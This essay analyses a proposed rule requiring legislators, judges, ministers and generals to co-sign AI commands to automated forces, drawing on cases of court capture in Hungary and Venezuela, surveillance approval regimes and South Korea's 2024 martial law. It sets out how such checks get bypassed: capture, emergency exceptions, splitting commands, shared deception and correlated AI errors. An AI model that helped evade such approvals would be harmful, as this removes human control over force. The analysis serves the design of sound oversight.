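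The model still suggests two precautions. Approvers should have something valuable to lose by signing corruptly, such as a secure and well-paid position. A government also shouldn't assume that voters will defend the rule, because voters who come to believe that the rich have bought the judges and legislators may support a leader who promises to abolish those officials' veto.

### Party loyalty

Madison wrote before the United States had national parties. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that parties soon undermined the rivalry he expected between the branches. In their view, politicians mostly want to win elections and enact their policies, and both depend more on their party than on their branch. When one party holds the presidency and Congress, its legislators have reasons to help the president and few reasons to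 guard the powers of Congress. The rivalry returns when different parties control the two branches.

In *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force* (2005), William Howell and Jon Pevehouse examined how often American presidents undertook military operations in each quarter from 1945 to 2000. Presidents used major force more often when their party was stronger in Congress, but its strength made no detectable difference to minor operations. This suggests that a legislature's willingness to restrain a president depends on which party controls it. However, the study covered mostly foreign operations that presidents considered lawful, so it doesn't show how legislators would respond to an order to surround parliament.

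Evidence on investigations is more mixed. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that Congress conducted about as many high-profile investigations of the executive when one party controlled both branches as when control was divided. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz's *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (2008) used a broader count and found that investigations were more frequent and more intensive under divided government, particularly when the parties were internally united. The difference between the studies fits the party explanation reasonably well, because American parties were less disciplined during much of Mayhew's period than they are now.

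*Government corruption and legislative procedures* models bribery in legislatures with one or two chambers, where lobbies offer legislators money and voters offer them re-election. A second chamber makes legislators more accountable when the same party controls both, but not necessarily when opposing parties do, so we can't assume that divided control cures corruption. However, the model depends on voters punishing legislators at the next election, and the worst AI commands could prevent that election from happening.

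A constitution that separates the president from the legislature doesn't guarantee rivalry between them either. Robinson and Torvik assume in *Endogenous Presidentialism* that presidents have more power over their own coalition than prime ministers do. If so, a presidential system can separate powers more clearly than a parliamentary one without checking them more effectively. The problem is more obvious in a parliamentary system, where the government normally holds office with the support of a majority in parliament. A signature from a legislator in that majority may add little to a minister's.

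Adding an opposition member to the pool of legislative approvers wouldn't solve this if any of the three legislators can sign, because the president will go to one who supports him. The law would have to require the opposition member's signature, or the signatures of all three legislators. Either rule would give the opposition a veto and make deadlock more likely, including over legitimate commands it opposed for partisan reasons.

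Different electorates offer a weaker form of protection. *Towards a theory of bicameralism* (Grofman and Brunell, 2012) develops an older argument that the more two chambers' voters differ, the harder it is for one coalition to control both. A government could apply this by taking approvers from chambers elected at different times or in different districts. Grofman and Brunell add that the protection weakens when members trade votes across the chambers. A legislator in one chamber might approve a command in return for help from members of the other with a bill he cares about.

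### Dependence through appointment

Judges and officers usually don't stand for election under a party's name, so their independence depends more on how they get and keep their jobs. Madison wrote in *Federalist* 51 that the members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. He made an exception for judges, partly because they served for life and so would soon stop depending on whoever had appointed them.

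A shared appointing authority can make approvers dependent by granting or withholding a new term, a promotion or a good job afterwards. It can also choose people who already agree with it and need no reward, like the judge from the rich minority in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, who upholds the bargain without taking a bribe. Life tenure or a single long term reduces the pressure on approvers after their appointment, but it doesn't stop the authority from choosing loyal people. It can even make choosing them more valuable, because they stay longer.

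Suppose a president appoints the ministers and military chiefs, and his party's majority in the legislature chooses its approvers and confirms the judges. The twelve approvers work in four institutions, but one political group has selected them all. They may still disagree. Judges sometimes rule against the presidents who appointed them, and in South Korea in 2024 some officers held back from carrying out the president's orders. But whoever controls appointments has many chances to find or create the one compliant person he needs in each institution.

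To keep approvers independent, a law would need to split the power to choose them. A panel of senior judges could pick the judicial approvers, for example, and the opposition could pick some of the legislative ones. Independence also depends on how easily a leader can dismiss an approver, which is partly a question of constitutional law. But a party with enough votes can change the appointment rules, as happened in Hungary.

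### How capture happened in Hungary and Venezuela

Fidesz, the Hungarian party led by Viktor Orbán, and a small ally won the parliamentary election of April 2010 with about 53% of the party-list vote, which the electoral system turned into 68% of the seats. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and two thirds of its members could amend the constitution. That threshold was intended to require broad agreement, but the alliance now had enough seats to meet it alone.

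The new majority began by changing how judges were appointed to the Constitutional Court. A committee with one member from each party in parliament had nominated them, which gave the opposition a say. In the summer of 2010, parliament changed the committee to reflect the parties' share of seats, so Fidesz could nominate judges alone. That autumn, after the court struck down a retroactive tax, parliament took away most of its power to review tax and budget laws. In 2011, parliament enlarged the court from eleven judges to fifteen and filled the new seats. It also adopted a new constitution, which took effect in January 2012.

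Parliament also lowered the retirement age for judges on the ordinary courts from 70 to 62, which forced out well over two hundred of them, including many senior ones. It ended the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, more than three years early. The Constitutional Court still had enough earlier appointees to resist, and in July 2012 it struck down the new retirement age. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled against the retirement age that November, but by then many of the judges had lost their positions. In March 2013, parliament wrote into the constitution several measures that the Constitutional Court had rejected, and barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. Judges chosen by Fidesz became a majority on the court during 2013.

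Hungary's governing alliance won two thirds of the seats again in 2014, 2018 and 2022. In 2023, while the EU was withholding money, parliament gave more authority to a council of judges, and the European Commission released about €10 billion that December. Outside pressure therefore won back some judicial independence, but more than a decade after the capture began.

Venezuela's government took longer to gain control of the country's highest court. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998 and held a constitutional assembly in 1999. That December, 72% of those voting approved the new constitution, which replaced a two-chamber legislature with a single chamber and gave the president more power. In 2000, Chávez gained authority to rule by decree for a year. In 2004, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, the National Assembly enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and allowed a simple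 majority to approve new ones. Five judges resigned in protest, so Chávez could nominate 17, a majority of the enlarged court.

Later events in Venezuela showed that a court can remain captured after the legislature changes hands. In December 2015, the opposition won two thirds of the seats in the National Assembly. Before the new members took their seats, the outgoing Assembly appointed 13 more judges to the Supreme Court. The court suspended several new members, which ended the opposition's two-thirds majority, and then declared the Assembly's acts void. In March 2017, the court announced that it would take over the Assembly's powers. After protests, it withdrew part of that decision within days. Later that year, the government created a separate Constituent Assembly, which took over lawmaking.

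A cross-branch rule would have faced a difficult test in those months. The elected legislature was independent of the president, so its approvers might well have refused an unlawful command. But the court could have ruled that they no longer held office, and the government could have offered signatures from the Constituent Assembly instead. A captured institution that decides disputes about who belongs to the others can therefore supply their signatures as well as its own. The system that checks signatures would need a list of legitimate approvers that no single institution could change.

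### How long capture takes

Hungary's new constitution took effect about 20 months after the 2010 election, and Fidesz appointees became a majority on the Constitutional Court about three years after the election. Venezuela enlarged its Supreme Court about five years after Chávez took office. Ecuador's timeline was closer to Hungary's. Correa took office in January 2007, and by April he had won a referendum on holding a constitutional convention. His party won 80 of the convention's 130 seats, and the convention began by dissolving Congress. In September 2008, 64% of voters approved a constitution that strengthened the presidency.

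In Bolivia, a two-thirds requirement limited what Evo Morales's party could get but didn't prevent it from gaining influence over the courts. The party had a majority in the constitutional assembly but not two thirds, and Acemoglu and colleagues report that it failed to get a single-chamber legislature or unlimited re-election. The new constitution, which 61% of voters approved in January 2009, still greatly strengthened the president. A law passed in early 2010 then let Morales appoint five Supreme Court judges and ten members of the Constitutional Tribunal.

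Staggered terms, which end at different times so that no leader can replace everyone at once, slowed the government's capture of Hungary's constitutional court. In 2012 there were still enough judges appointed before 2010 to rule against the government. But the government shortened the delay by enlarging the court, as Venezuela's did. Staggering works only while a government can't add seats, end terms early or change the court's powers.

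Staggered terms also protect a court better when a president needs a majority of its judges than when he needs only one signature. Suppose the three judicial approvers in the example serve staggered nine-year terms, so that one seat falls vacant every three years, and a new president controls the appointments. He can fill one seat within three years, which is enough under the cross-branch rule. If the law required two judges to sign, he would have to wait between three and six years, and a term limit might end his presidency before then.

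Capture happened in both Hungary and Venezuela, so they can't show how often such protections succeed. Milan Svolik's *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015) used cross-national data to distinguish democracies that ended in coups from those in which an elected leader took over. The risk of a coup fell sharply once a democracy had lasted long enough, but Svolik found no similar fall in the risk of takeover by an incumbent. An old constitution therefore gives less assurance against takeover by an elected leader than against a coup.

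People also disagree about whether some of these changes were capture. Supporters of Chávez, Correa and Morales thought that a corrupt elite had already captured the state. In Bolivia, satisfaction with democracy rose from 24% in 2005 to 50% in 2009, according to surveys cited by Acemoglu and colleagues. Higher satisfaction doesn't make the courts any more independent of the president, but it helps explain why removing a check can be popular. Voters could also support removing a cross-branch rule for AI if a leader persuaded them that it protected privileged officials.

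### Deceived by the same information

A single deception, like the forged intelligence report in the earlier example, can persuade honest approvers from every party to approve a command. A president who controls what the approvers are told is well placed to attempt one.

Congress's authorization of war against Iraq in October 2002 shows how legislators can depend on an assessment they share with the executive. Shortly before the vote, the intelligence agencies gave Congress a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Both chambers approved the use of force by large majorities. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the estimate's major judgments were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports. Legislators had other reasons for their votes, including party and public opinion, so the estimate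 alone doesn't explain the result. But because Congress and the executive relied on the same evidence, their agreement was weaker confirmation than it appeared.

AI could increase this dependence. Rozenshtein (2025), an American law professor who used to work on national security at the Department of Justice, points out in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that Congress relies on the executive for the information it needs to oversee the executive. Classification hides the details of military operations, and the AI systems behind them may be too opaque for even the responsible officials to explain. Rozenshtein adds that a president's own AI systems might soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. If those systems also wrote the summary each approver saw, the person requesting a command would control much of the evidence for it.

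*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) makes a more theoretical argument about a superintelligent AI with limited authority to govern. The several checks on an institution such as a central bank can work independently because the people doing the checking can understand what the institution does. If an AI's abilities far exceed theirs, the checks begin to fail together, since each depends on the same human capacity for oversight. This is an extreme case, because current approval systems would keep the decision with people. But a milder version of the problem arises whenever a legislator, a judge and a general can't evaluate an AI's threat assessment and all have to trust it.

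Each institution can have its own staff and systems. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, partly to avoid depending on the president's budget office for estimates. The office has often disagreed with administrations of both parties, which shows that a legislature can build and keep a separate source of expertise. But budget analysts work largely with data that other people can examine, while legislative staff investigating a reported attack might have only the photographs and intercepted messages that the executive chose to release.

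The Iraq estimate also offers evidence for separate staffs. The State Department's intelligence office disputed the claim about a nuclear programme, and specialists at the Energy Department doubted that certain aluminium tubes were meant for enriching uranium. These analysts worked inside the executive but had their own expertise, and they were right. Their objections appeared in the full classified document, which few legislators are known to have read. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and had read it, voted against the war. A separate assessment helps only if the approvers receive it and have time to consider it.

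Giving each institution a different AI model would make their judgments only partly independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or design tended to make more similar mistakes, so using different ones should help somewhat. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The tests didn't involve threat assessments or deliberate deception, so the 60% figure can't be applied directly to approvers. Still, if a legislator's AI model agrees with the president's, that agreement is weaker evidence than he might think, especially if both models have analysed the same forged video. He could learn more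 by checking with someone at the parliament.

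## What has happened where two branches already approve force or surveillance?

Several democracies give one branch of government a check on another's use of surveillance or military force. In Britain and the United States, judges must approve certain surveillance warrants. Germany's parliament must consent to armed deployments, and South Korea's parliament can vote to end martial law. None of these arrangements covers AI commands, and each involves two branches instead of four institutions, so their figures are only analogies for a cross-branch rule. But officials have used them in real emergencies, and have sometimes bypassed the second approver.

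### A minister and a judge in Britain

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British intelligence agency that wants to read someone's messages first applies to a minister, usually the Home Secretary or the Foreign Secretary. If the minister decides that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, reviews the decision. The agency can't start until both have agreed. This procedure is known as the "double lock". For police hacking, a senior officer takes the minister's place. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and only the chief commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, can overrule the refusal.

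In an emergency, such as an imminent threat to someone's life, the minister can issue the warrant alone. A commissioner must then review it within three working days. If the commissioner rejects the warrant, the surveillance has to stop, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected.

Refusals are very rare. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (IPCO, 2025) shows that commissioners considered 3,059 warrants to intercept communications in 2024 and refused one. They considered 3,036 warrants to hack devices and refused eight. Across all the powers they review, they refused 13 applications. About 14% of the interception and hacking warrants they approved (829 of 6,086) were urgent.

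Officials may also start to treat ordinary requests as urgent. Investigators often ask for communications data, which reveals who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. These requests don't go through the double lock, and staff at IPCO decide most of them. IPCO found that investigators were giving more and more of them a priority grade meant only for urgent needs. An investigator who chooses that grade gets a faster answer and gives up nothing. A president who wanted to send armed vehicles into the capital would have a much stronger motive to declare an emergency if that let him act first and seek signatures later.

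The commissioners also depend on the government for money and information. The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants they review, sets IPCO's budget and reduced it by about 4% for 2025/26. In 2023, the Foreign Secretary refused to let Leveson see certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The government released them in September 2024, after he challenged the decision. A government that wanted weaker scrutiny could cut the budget or withhold documents without changing who has to sign warrants, though neither episode shows that a commissioner approved a bad warrant.

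### The American intelligence court

In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires the government to get a judge's approval before it wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist inside the country. A senior national security official certifies the application, the Attorney General or a deputy approves it, and one judge of a special court then reviews it. The Chief Justice picks the court's eleven members from serving federal judges.

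If that judge refuses, the government can appeal, but it can't take the same application to one of his colleagues. The cross-branch rule in the example is less strict, because a president turned down by one judge could try the other two. A law could fix this by assigning each command to a particular judge and making his refusal count for the whole judiciary.

The court's rules normally require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance immediately but must inform a judge and apply within seven days.

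Two official counts of how often the court refuses give very different impressions. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counts final applications. In 2025, 250 of these asked for electronic surveillance, and the court approved all of them, changing eight. Since 2015, the law has also required the courts to publish their own figures, which appear in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. These figures count proposed applications, before the government has responded to a judge's concerns. Of 257 proposals for surveillance or physical searches in 2025, the court granted 157 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three entirely.

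The court therefore changed or refused 39% of the proposals. Most of these changes and refusals are missing from the first count because government lawyers revise or withdraw a proposal once they learn the judge is unhappy with it. Applications for business records show the same effect, though there were only three in 2025. The court modified all three by its own count and none by the department's.

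The totals don't separate the court's large changes from its small ones. In 2013, the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate that the court had kept its own tally for three months and found that its questions or decisions had led to substantive changes in about 24% of applications.

The government can also collect a lot of information without an individual warrant. In 2025, the FBI made about 29,200 requests through national security letters, which it can issue without a judge to obtain certain business and subscriber records. Under another program, Section 702, the court approves general procedures for a year at a time and the agencies choose the targets. There were more than 200,000 targets in 2024, all foreigners abroad. These powers differ from wiretapping a person in the United States, so the figures don't show that anyone is evading the court. But they show that a second approver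 may see only a small part of what a government does. A rule for AI commands would have the same problem if officials could divide a dangerous command into several smaller ones that needed no approval.

### German soldiers and the Bundestag

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, to send armed forces into action. Under the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, the cabinet decides first, then sends the Bundestag a request stating the mission's purpose, legal basis, location, length, cost and maximum number of soldiers. Members can accept or reject the request by simple majority, but they can't amend it. If a mission is minor, the government can circulate the request and treat it as approved after seven days, unless a party group or 5% of members ask for a debate. The Bundestag can also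 withdraw its consent.

Two branches can approve the use of force within days. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, the German cabinet approved a mission against Islamic State on 1 December, and the Bundestag consented on 4 December. Three days is fast for a parliament, but far too slow for a command that has to take effect within the hour.

The act therefore lets the government send soldiers without prior consent when danger is imminent, or when a public debate would endanger people the soldiers are trying to rescue. The government must then ask for consent as soon as it can, and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses. German soldiers began flying people out of Kabul on 16 August 2021, after the Taliban took the city. The Bundestag consented on 25 August and the flights ended the next day, so a refusal would have shortened the mission by about a day.

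When an operation is even faster, the Bundestag may not get a vote at all. In February 2011, two German military aircraft carrying armed soldiers flew 132 people out of Libya. The government didn't seek consent, arguing that the flight was humanitarian and not an armed deployment. The Constitutional Court rejected that argument in 2015, but held that because the mission was already over, the government only had to inform the Bundestag. Few people objected to this rescue, but an automated force could finish a much less welcome operation just as quickly, and an approval requirement with this kind of emergency exception would do little to restrain it.

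The Bundestag has voted on well over a hundred requests since 1994 and has never refused one. A German government normally has a majority in the Bundestag, and it can drop or change a mission its own members dislike before making a request. Members can't amend a request, so any bargaining has to happen beforehand, mostly in private.

The need for parliamentary approval constrained the German government in 2001, but the government found a way to overcome it. That August, so many members of the governing parties opposed a mission to Macedonia that it passed only with opposition votes. In November, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder wanted to commit up to 3,900 soldiers to the American-led campaign that followed the September 11 attacks. He combined the request with a vote of confidence, so that anyone who rejected the mission would also be voting to bring down the government. Eight members of the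 Greens, his coalition partner, opposed the mission, but four of them voted yes to keep the government in power and are officially recorded as approving it. The mission passed with two votes more than it needed.

### One night in Seoul

Under South Korea's constitution, the president can declare martial law without the National Assembly's approval, but must lift it if a majority of all the Assembly's members vote to end it. On the night of 3 December 2024, a meeting of ministers failed to stop President Yoon's decree, and about three hours later the Assembly voted to lift it.

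| Time (approximate) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:17 pm | Yoon meets a selected group of ministers for about five minutes |
| 10:27 pm | He declares martial law on television |
| 11:00 pm | A military decree bans political activity, including the Assembly's |
| 11:50 pm | The first helicopters land at the Assembly |
| 12:30 am | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 1:00 am | 190 of the 300 lawmakers vote to lift martial law |
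| 4:30 am | Yoon announces that he will comply, and the cabinet approves |

The ministers belonged to the president's branch, and he could dismiss them. Several later said they had objected, but he went ahead. In January 2026, a trial court sentenced the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, to 23 years in prison. The court found that Han had helped make the meeting look lawful when his office gave him a duty to restrain the president. He appealed the verdict.

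Yoon couldn't dismiss the lawmakers or choose which of them took part, but he tried to keep them out. The Speaker climbed over a fence to get in. Soldiers were already in the building, but he waited for staff to file the motion properly so that nobody could dispute the vote later.

Party loyalty also mattered, as it did in the American studies of Congress and military force. Lifting martial law required 151 votes. The motion got 190, and 172 of them came from lawmakers outside Yoon's party. Only 18 of his party's 108 members took part. Some of the others couldn't get in or had gathered at party headquarters, so their absence doesn't prove they supported the decree. Still, we can't assume that an Assembly controlled by Yoon's party would have acted in time.

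Requiring a majority also helped, because a few members loyal to Yoon couldn't act for the Assembly. If the rule had accepted any lawmaker's signature, one loyal member would have been enough.

The reluctance of soldiers and police gave the Assembly time to vote, and an earlier case suggests what might have happened without it. In May 1980, General Chun Doo-hwan already controlled the army when the cabinet met to extend martial law to the whole country. Armed soldiers lined the building, and the ministers approved the extension in about eight minutes without debate. The Assembly could demand an end to martial law then too, and was due to meet a few days later, but troops kept the lawmakers out and the vote never took place. The same two checks existed on both occasions, and neither worked in 1980, when the army obeyed. Obedience wasn't the only difference, since South Korea was far less democratic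 in 1980 and no crowds were filming the soldiers on their phones.

The court rulings against Yoon came between four and 19 months after the decree. In December 2025, the Constitutional Court also removed the national police chief, whose officers had blocked lawmakers. These rulings may deter the next president, but they came too late to protect the Assembly that night, and judges might never have made them if the decree had stayed in force.

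### Rubber stamps and corrected requests

Critics often call the judges who approve surveillance a rubber stamp because they refuse so few requests. The low refusal rate is also consistent with defenders' explanation, which is that officials don't submit requests they expect to lose and judges get weak requests corrected instead of refusing them.

Suppose a judge refuses two of 1,000 requests. Those two may have been the only unjustified requests, or there may have been 200 unjustified requests, of which he missed 198. His refusal rate is 0.2% in both cases. But if independent reviewers re-examined a random sample of 100 approved requests, they would expect to find no unjustified ones in the first case and about 20 in the second.

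Records of what happens before the final decision help a little. The next table adds two comparisons, British communications data and Canada. In Canada, a retired judge called the Intelligence Commissioner must approve some spying and cybersecurity activities after a minister authorizes them. The Canadian figures come from the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2025 Annual Report tabled in Parliament* (2026).

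| Arrangement | Refused outright | Questioned, returned or changed |
|---|---|---|
| British judicial commissioners, 2024 | About 0.2% | About 1% questioned |
| British communications data, 2024 | 0.02% | 9% returned |
| American intelligence court, proposals, 2025 | 1.2% | 38% modified or denied in part |
| Canadian Intelligence Commissioner, 2025 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 approved only in part |
| German Bundestag, since 1994 | None | No official count |

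British figures on requests for communications data are the clearest evidence that refusals can be a poor measure of scrutiny. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of requests officials rejected fell from 244 to 65, while the number they returned for more work rose from 23,596 to 29,129. The most common reason in 2024 was that the applicant hadn't shown the data to be necessary. Someone who looked only at rejections would conclude that the officials had become more lenient. However, these officials aren't judges and handle hundreds of thousands of requests a year, so they may not review requests the way the commissioners do.

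The commissioners asked agencies for more information in 93 cases in 2024, about seven times as many as they refused. Most of the agencies supplied it or revised the application, and then got approval. In Canada, the commissioner added 33 remarks to his 14 decisions, raising legal or factual concerns that didn't affect the outcome. These exchanges show that someone read the request, but not that the approver would have stopped a determined minister, because an agency can resubmit the same plan with better wording.

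Some requests are also easy to approve. In a British case from 2024, an anonymous caller told a journalist where to find an explosive device, and the police wanted the journalist's call records to identify the caller. The law protects journalists' sources, so a commissioner had to approve the request, and did. If most requests are like this one, a careful judge will rarely refuse. Leveson explains the low number of refusals similarly, writing that applicants consistently understand what the law requires. But he runs the system, so his opinion can't settle whether that explanation is right.

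### What audits have found

Better evidence comes from auditors who compare approved requests with the files behind them. In December 2019, the US Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported on the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FBI had obtained a warrant and three renewals, each from a different judge. The inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. The FBI had left out evidence in Page's favour, and one of its lawyers had altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for another agency. The lawyer later pleaded guilty. The department conceded that at least two of the four warrants had lacked a sufficient basis.

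Four judges approved these applications, but all four relied on the FBI for the facts, so a fifth judge would probably have made little difference.

The inspector general then examined 29 other applications, from eight FBI offices, to see whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI is supposed to keep a file with evidence for every factual claim in an application. For four of the 29, it couldn't find the file or may never have made one. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or claims without adequate support, about 20 per application on average. Many were small, such as a wrong date. The department later told the court that only two of the errors were material and that neither invalidated a warrant.

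These audits strongly suggest that the court's approval didn't guarantee accurate applications. They don't prove that the judges were deferential, since a judge can't notice a fact the FBI has hidden. They also don't show how many warrants a fully informed judge would have refused. The inspector general didn't choose the 29 applications at random, and the department that requested the warrants also decided which errors mattered.

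In Britain, public reporting concentrates on what happens after approval. The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors to IPCO in 2024, up from 222 the year before. MI5, the domestic security service, found cameras that had kept taking pictures after their authorization ended. IPCO judged none of the 2024 errors serious, which in British law means causing significant harm to someone. For 2025, it judged four serious, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). IPCO also criticized GCHQ, the electronic spying agency, for losing track of thousands of memory sticks and other storage devices. Some may hold material collected under warrants, according to Martin's *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (2026).

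Error counts are as ambiguous as refusal rates, because a rising count can be a sign of better supervision. Much of the increase at MI5 came from stricter internal auditing, which found more typing mistakes. Most of the errors also concern how agencies used a warrant, not whether a commissioner should have approved it. Still, they suggest that an approval rule for AI should make commands expire automatically, so that a force permitted to guard a building for one night doesn't stay for a week.

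In a more serious British case, MI5 gave false evidence to two courts. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) announced that an inquiry into MI5's handling of an informant had found serious and systemic failures. The case did not concern a warrant, but the commissioners rely on MI5 to tell them why it needs one.

### Data that could settle the question

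Governments could collect much better evidence on whether approvers are too deferential by keeping every draft of a request and recording whether the approver's questions changed the planned action or only its description. They could also have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of approved requests, with full access to the underlying files. If requests are assigned to judges at random, large differences in their refusal rates would suggest that some are too lenient or others too strict.

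Requests that officials never send are harder to count. An agency could record which proposals its lawyers reject and why, although people who know the record will be read may write it to look careful. A historian with access to German cabinet papers could look for missions that ministers abandoned because they expected to lose the vote. Without that evidence, the Bundestag's approval of every request shows very little about its influence.

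Dangerous AI commands might be so rare that a government could never learn much from how often approvers refuse them. If it sent five a year, and the approvers refused one in ten on average, they would still approve all five in 59% of years. The government could instead run drills, in which it sends approvers a realistic but flawed request without telling them it is a test, and blocks the machines from acting on it. It would learn more about the approvers from twenty drills than from years of genuine commands. But an approver who has seen many drills may assume that a real request is another one, and sign it without much thought.

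## How often do rules that need several institutions end in deadlock?

Rules that require several institutions to agree deadlock at very different rates. Between 2001 and 2012, the American Congress and president left 34% to 71% of major issues unresolved in each two-year term. The Council of the European Union needs a supermajority of governments to pass most laws, yet it rarely deadlocks. Cyprus gave its two communities separate vetoes in 1960 and never formed the army its constitution called for.

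These records are only analogies for AI commands, and they mix several kinds of failure. The office may be vacant, or the approver may be absent, disagree with the request, or be holding out for something else. These causes last for different lengths of time and need different remedies.

### Why approvals go missing

Absence matters most when a rule measures votes against the full membership, because staying away then has the same effect as voting no. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2000) gives the example of the European Parliament, where some amendments needed a majority of all members, present or not. The Parliament had 626 members at the time, so these amendments needed 314 votes, or about three quarters of those present when a third of the members were away. Members divided their time between Strasbourg, Brussels and home, so the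 Parliament's leaders concentrated votes on Wednesdays.

Deputies can help with commands that arrive at three in the morning, where scheduling doesn't. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, went into hospital on 1 January 2024, and his deputy took over some of his duties the next day. Neither she nor the White House learned that he was in hospital until 4 January.

Vacancies can last much longer. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces American campaign finance law, has six seats and needs four votes for any important decision. Garrett (2025), in *Federal Election Commission*, lists three earlier periods when the FEC had too few members to act, lasting about six, nine and six months. The fourth began on 1 May 2025, after President Trump removed one commissioner and two others resigned. A further resignation left only two commissioners. According to Greenwood (2026),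 in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, the FEC still couldn't act in early December 2026, 19 months after it lost its quorum.

In the year before that, the FEC closed 180 enforcement cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the* (2026) reported that by October 2026 the FEC had closed none since, while its backlog had doubled in a year, from 154 cases to 307. When two members of Congress asked the FEC to help stop AI chatbots from misleading voters, a commissioner replied that it could not proceed. The FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), filed in court, states that the agency also can't authorize lawyers to defend it against some lawsuits. Nearly a third of the waiting cases are approaching a five-year legal time limit, according to Greenwood, and some will expire before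 the FEC can act on them.

A government can also create or prolong a vacancy. Trump named no new FEC commissioners for more than nine months, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026), and the Senate then took about nine more months to hold a hearing. Under the cross-branch rule in the example, three empty judicial posts would stop every command. A president who wanted to use the automated force lawfully would have a reason to fill them, but one who wanted to get rid of the rule might leave them empty and cite the deadlock as proof that he had to act without a judge.

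Disagreement on the merits is harder to classify as a failure. On 29 August 2013, eight days after a chemical attack near Damascus, the British government asked the House of Commons to support possible strikes on Syria. The motion lost by 285 votes to 272, and Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result, although no law required him to ask. An opposition version with stricter conditions had already lost by 332 to 220. Some members who voted against one text voted for the other, so there may have been a majority for military action on some terms, even though both texts failed. Supporters of the strikes could call this deadlock, while opponents could say parliament had done its job.

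The FEC can face the same problem even when all its seats are filled. No more than three commissioners may belong to one party, and Garrett notes that this sometimes makes four votes hard to reach.

Finally, approvers can withhold consent to win something unrelated to the request. In 2023, Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama blocked the promotions of generals and admirals because he opposed a Pentagon policy that covered travel costs for service members seeking abortions. He had no complaint about most of the officers. The Senate normally approves military promotions in large groups, but any senator can object and force individual votes. White (2023), in *700 hours of voting required to bypass Tuberville hold*, cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that approving the blocked promotions this way would take 30 days of nonstop voting.

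Tuberville's hold on military promotions lasted about ten months. Defense One (2023) reported that some posts stood empty and others had temporary occupants until he gave way that December and the Senate confirmed 425 promotions. He won no concessions from the Biden administration, but holding out can work. In 2020, Senator Tammy Duckworth held up 1,100 promotions until the Defense Department promised not to retaliate against an officer, Alexander Vindman, according to WORLD's *Military promotions stalled while Pentagon, Congress work out*.

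One legislator couldn't do this under the cross-branch rule, because a request he refused could go to either of his two colleagues. If the law named a single approver for the legislature, or the three legislators followed a party leader's instructions, one person could again block every command until an unrelated demand was met.

### When can veto players agree?

Tsebelis (1995) developed a general theory of disagreement between institutions in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, arguing that policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous, their positions move further apart, and the members of each become more united.

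An example shows how the first two work. Suppose 20 automated vehicles guard the capital, and several institutions must agree to change that number. Each prefers whatever is closer to the number it wants. A president who wants 60 would accept anything from 21 to 99, since all of these are closer to 60 than 20 is. A legislature that wants 40 would accept only 21 to 59.

| Veto players and the number each wants | New numbers they would all accept |
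|---|---|
| President 60 | 21 to 99 |
| President 60, legislature 40 | 21 to 59 |
| President 60, legislature 30 | 21 to 39 |
| President 60, legislature 30, judge 50 | 21 to 39 |
| President 60, legislature 30, judge 50, general 10 | None |

Requiring the legislature's approval halves the range of possible changes, and moving the legislature's preference further from the president's halves the range again. Also requiring approval from a general who wants fewer vehicles than the capital already has makes any change impossible.

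Adding the judge makes no difference, because the number she wants lies between the president's and the legislature's. She therefore prefers any change that both of them prefer to the present number. Tsebelis calls a veto player in this position "absorbed". In France, for example, the president's signature on government decrees matters little when he and the parliamentary majority are on the same side. But in 1986 the Socialist president, François Mitterrand, refused to sign decrees from a right-wing government, which had to pass the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws.

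In a cross-branch rule, an absorbed approver wouldn't add to honest disagreement, but she could still stop an unlawful command that the others signed because someone had bribed or threatened them. However, her absence or an empty seat would still cause deadlock. The theory doesn't cover this risk because it compares only what veto players want, not whether they are available.

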